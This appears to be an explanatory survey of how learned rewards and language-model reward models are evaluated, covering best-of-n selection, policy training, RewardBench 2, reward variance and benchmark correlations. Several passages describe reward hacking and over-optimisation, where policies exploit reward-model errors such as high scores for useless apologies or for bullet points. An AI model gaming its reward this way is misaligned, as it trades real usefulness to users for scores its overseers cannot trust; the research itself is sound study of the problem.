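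A large distance between a learned reward and the true one doesn't prove that the learned reward will fail. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. They imagine an environment that moves to a random state at every step, whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however wrong the learned reward is. This argument holds only if the rewards don't depend on the action. If the true reward is for pressing a left button and the learned reward is for pressing a right one, an agent trained on the learned reward will do worse even when the states are random. But many rewards depend only on states, and any distance that separates two of those will be above zero in some environment where training on the wrong one causes no regret.

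STARC's lower bound is compatible with this because it applies to one environment at a time. In the random world, with rewards that depend only on states, the best and worst returns are equal and the STARC distance is zero. A measure that ignores the dynamics must give the same distance there as in an environment where the reward error would be disastrous.

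## Reward models for language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same choice between a slow test of the learned reward, which requires training a policy, and a quick one, which doesn't. They call the learned reward a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Developers usually fit it to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips.

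When the policy is a language model, the dynamics are trivial and never change. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word to the end of it. (A model that browses the web does act in an environment that responds, but the studies below test written answers.) Uses of a reward model differ instead in their prompts, which are the starting states, in the model that training starts from, and in how far training moves the policy away from that model.

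In language model training, the starting model matters more than in most control tasks, because training on a reward begins with a model that already writes fluently rather than with random weights. There is usually also a penalty for moving away from that model. If the reward model misjudges answers that the starting model hardly ever writes, those errors may not affect training, but they could affect training from another model that writes such answers often.

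### Choosing answers and training on them

Reward models have two main uses. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The language model doesn't change. In policy training, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, while policy training has no such limit. Suppose a model replies usefully 999 times in 1,000 and once with a long, useless apology, and the reward model gives the useful reply 0.80 and the apology 0.95. (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly.) Best-of-16 returns the apology only if it is among the 16 candidates, which happens 1.6% of the time. Under the earlier formula for penalised training, training multiplies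 each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The apology's probability rises to 2% with β = 0.05, and to more than 99.9% with a weaker penalty, β = 0.01.

Both methods take a lot of computation, so developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*. They collect pairs of answers, label the better one in each, and count how often the reward model scores it higher. This takes minutes and needs no policy. Like the distances between rewards, accuracy covers only the answers in the data.

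### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of both methods. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual questions, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the answers they selected. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger language models, but those got so many of the 16 answers right that which answer a reward model selected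 revealed little about it.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with PPO. They measured the trained policies on nine tests, on which the starting model averaged 54.1:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
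| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark score did not predict how well the trained policy scored. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest produced a policy that scored 59.8. There may have been little room for improvement, since a model trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3.

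The reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but the policies trained on them were barely better than the starting model. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model's lineage, rather than download the finished reward model.

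Tulu also wrote the answers in the best-of-16 test, so those results mean the Llama-based reward models must be good at scoring what Tulu writes before training. The trouble probably arises during training, either because the policy moves to answers they score wrongly or because the optimiser learns poorly from their scores. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker penalty and the gap remained, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still get a good score.

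### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward model can be accurate and still train a policy badly. Policy training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and the further above average it scores, the larger the increase. If all the answers the model is likely to write have nearly the same score, training barely changes their probabilities, even if the scores are in exactly the right order.

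They measure this with the *reward variance*, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the mean score over the policy's own answers. Take three equally likely answers, A, B and C, in order of true quality:

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Second reward model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

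The second reward model makes a mistake, but it pushes the policy towards A far harder. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variances differ by a factor of 1,900, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would also raise the variance, so the reward models are put on a common scale before they are compared.

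A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce a false negative when the training budget is limited. With best-of-n, though, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because best-of-n takes the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers. One reward model gives a high score only to the first, another gives a high score only to the second, and each gives all other answers the same low score. A starting model that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a starting model with the opposite tendencies. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no ranking of reward models can be right for every starting model. Their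 proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

They also ran experiments using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on its labels and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They then used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The squeezed reward model had perfect accuracy, but the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since one of the six was built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

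Some of the learned reward models beat ArmoRM for the first couple of passes, just as learned rewards had sometimes beaten the control in robot tasks. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under ArmoRM, and could fall.

### Over-optimisation

That later fall is called *over-optimisation*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that it often happens when a language model trains on a fixed reward model. It also happened with three of the frozen Atari rewards.

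The standard way to study over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and researchers track the gold model's score and a smaller model's score as a policy trains on the smaller model. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores measures the over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more data reduce it. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less.

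A more demanding test of a reward model is how good a policy gets before its gold score starts to fall, and how far the score falls afterwards. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran this test on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "Answer-Only" judges gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the reward model picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it.

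Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained on an Answer-Only judge was better than the one trained on a Thinking judge of the same size. Some Thinking judges also produced better policies when half-trained than they did later in training, when they were more accurate.

The result depended on when policy training stopped. With a trained four-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With the off-the-shelf version of the same judge, the rating peaked lower but was 542 at step 460. The trained judge is therefore the better choice if the policies are compared at their best checkpoints, but not if they are compared at the end of training.

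The gold judge is a weak point in this study. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but that doesn't show it can judge stories from a heavily trained policy. It is also an Answer-Only judge, so it may share biases with the Answer-Only judges that did better. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference in results.

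On tasks with an answer key, researchers can check the reward against the truth throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers per run from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat, so these runs showed no sign of over-optimisation. The new reward also ranked answers to the same question better than an older one. This improvement only partly carried over to the policy, because for many questions neither reward gave it a usable signal.

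### Conflicting correlations

Several recent benchmarks come with a figure for how well their scores predict the result of policy training. The figures disagree widely.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank answers that suit a given culture above others. They used 17 reward models to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, then tested the policies on cultural tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of an older English benchmark, explained less than 10%. Both benchmarks were compared against the same policies, so the policies can't account for the difference. This suggests that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is more informative when the benchmark's prompts resemble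 the intended use.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that explain their verdicts. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

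The judges' explanations differed much more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues give the example of a judge that correctly picks a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but picks it for its bullet points. A policy trained on this judge may learn to write bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation, and found that 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were too. This stricter score correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy.

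Both figures appear to rest on only seven judges: RRM-32B and six whose policies' scores Lai and colleagues list. Without RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score, so most of the difference between the two measures comes from that one judge. RRM-32B is the kind of judge a tester would want to catch, but one case is weak evidence that the stricter score would help catch another.

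Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. They used six reward models to train policies, each starting from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with no penalty for moving away from it. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the performance it produced was 0.371 for policy training and 0.257 for best-of-16. Ma and colleagues present this as strong support for their benchmark because two earlier ones did worse, but six reward models in random order would reach 0.371 or more about one time in four. The least accurate of the six produced the second-best policy.

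The results also show that a reward model can do more damage in training than in selection. In best-of-16 selection, all six reward models raised the average score, from 0.136 to between 0.179 and 0.226. In policy training, the best reward model raised the average to 0.333, but two of the six lowered it, one of them to 0.077.

The following table compares the figures for policy training:

| Source | Reward models | Starting policies | Correlation of accuracy with the trained policy's quality |
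|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | 17 | 1 | above 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 1 | 0.72, calculated from their scores |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 0.37 (ranks) |
| Lai and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | 7 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | 1 | −0.28 |

Which reward models a study includes can account for much of the disagreement. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the correlation across all 17 reward models is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 without the worst one, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and is −0.26 among the nine in the main group. A benchmark can therefore have a high correlation because it separates terrible reward models from reasonable ones, but developers rarely need to make that choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive relationship, with similarly accurate reward models leading to different policies.

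Every figure in the table comes from a single starting policy, so the table doesn't show whether the reward models would rank in the same order starting from a different one.

### How far a ranking carries over

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest true gain varied with the starting model. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every starting model. Training with it also increased the reward it assigned the most, but this did not lead to a larger true gain.

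Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why the same reward model error can matter for one starting model and not for another. In their simplified setting, the strength with which training pushes the policy toward an answer is the answer's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Suppose a model writes a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, 60% of the time, an excellent one, worth 1, 1% of the time, and worthless ones otherwise. The average score is 0.31, so the push is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 toward the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 toward the excellent one. A correct reward model therefore at first mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the policy moves toward the excellent answer instead. But if the starting model never writes the excellent answer,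 the same error keeps it from learning the mediocre one, which is the best it could have learned.

Shang and colleagues also proved that errors about very unlikely answers have little effect, but the longer training lasts, the rarer those answers have to be for the guarantee to hold. They used the theory to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to the errors likely to do harm for a given starting model. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

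As with environments, a ranking of reward models obtained with one starting model and one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another, or for longer training or a weaker penalty. Large differences are more likely to hold. A reward model trained on reversed labels will probably do badly everywhere, and Raychev and colleagues' Answer-Only judges won in most of their settings, which included policies of several sizes. Small differences in accuracy between good reward models are a poor basis for choosing one.

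Developers have an advantage over someone whose robot will work in an unfamiliar building, because they usually have the starting model and can collect prompts like those it will face. Before training, they can sample the model's answers, have people rank some of them, and check the reward model's accuracy and variance on those answers. This check would still have missed the problem with the Llama-based reward models, which chose well among Tulu's initial answers. To find such failures, developers have to train the model they intend to use for as long as they intend to train it, and have people judge its answers along the way.
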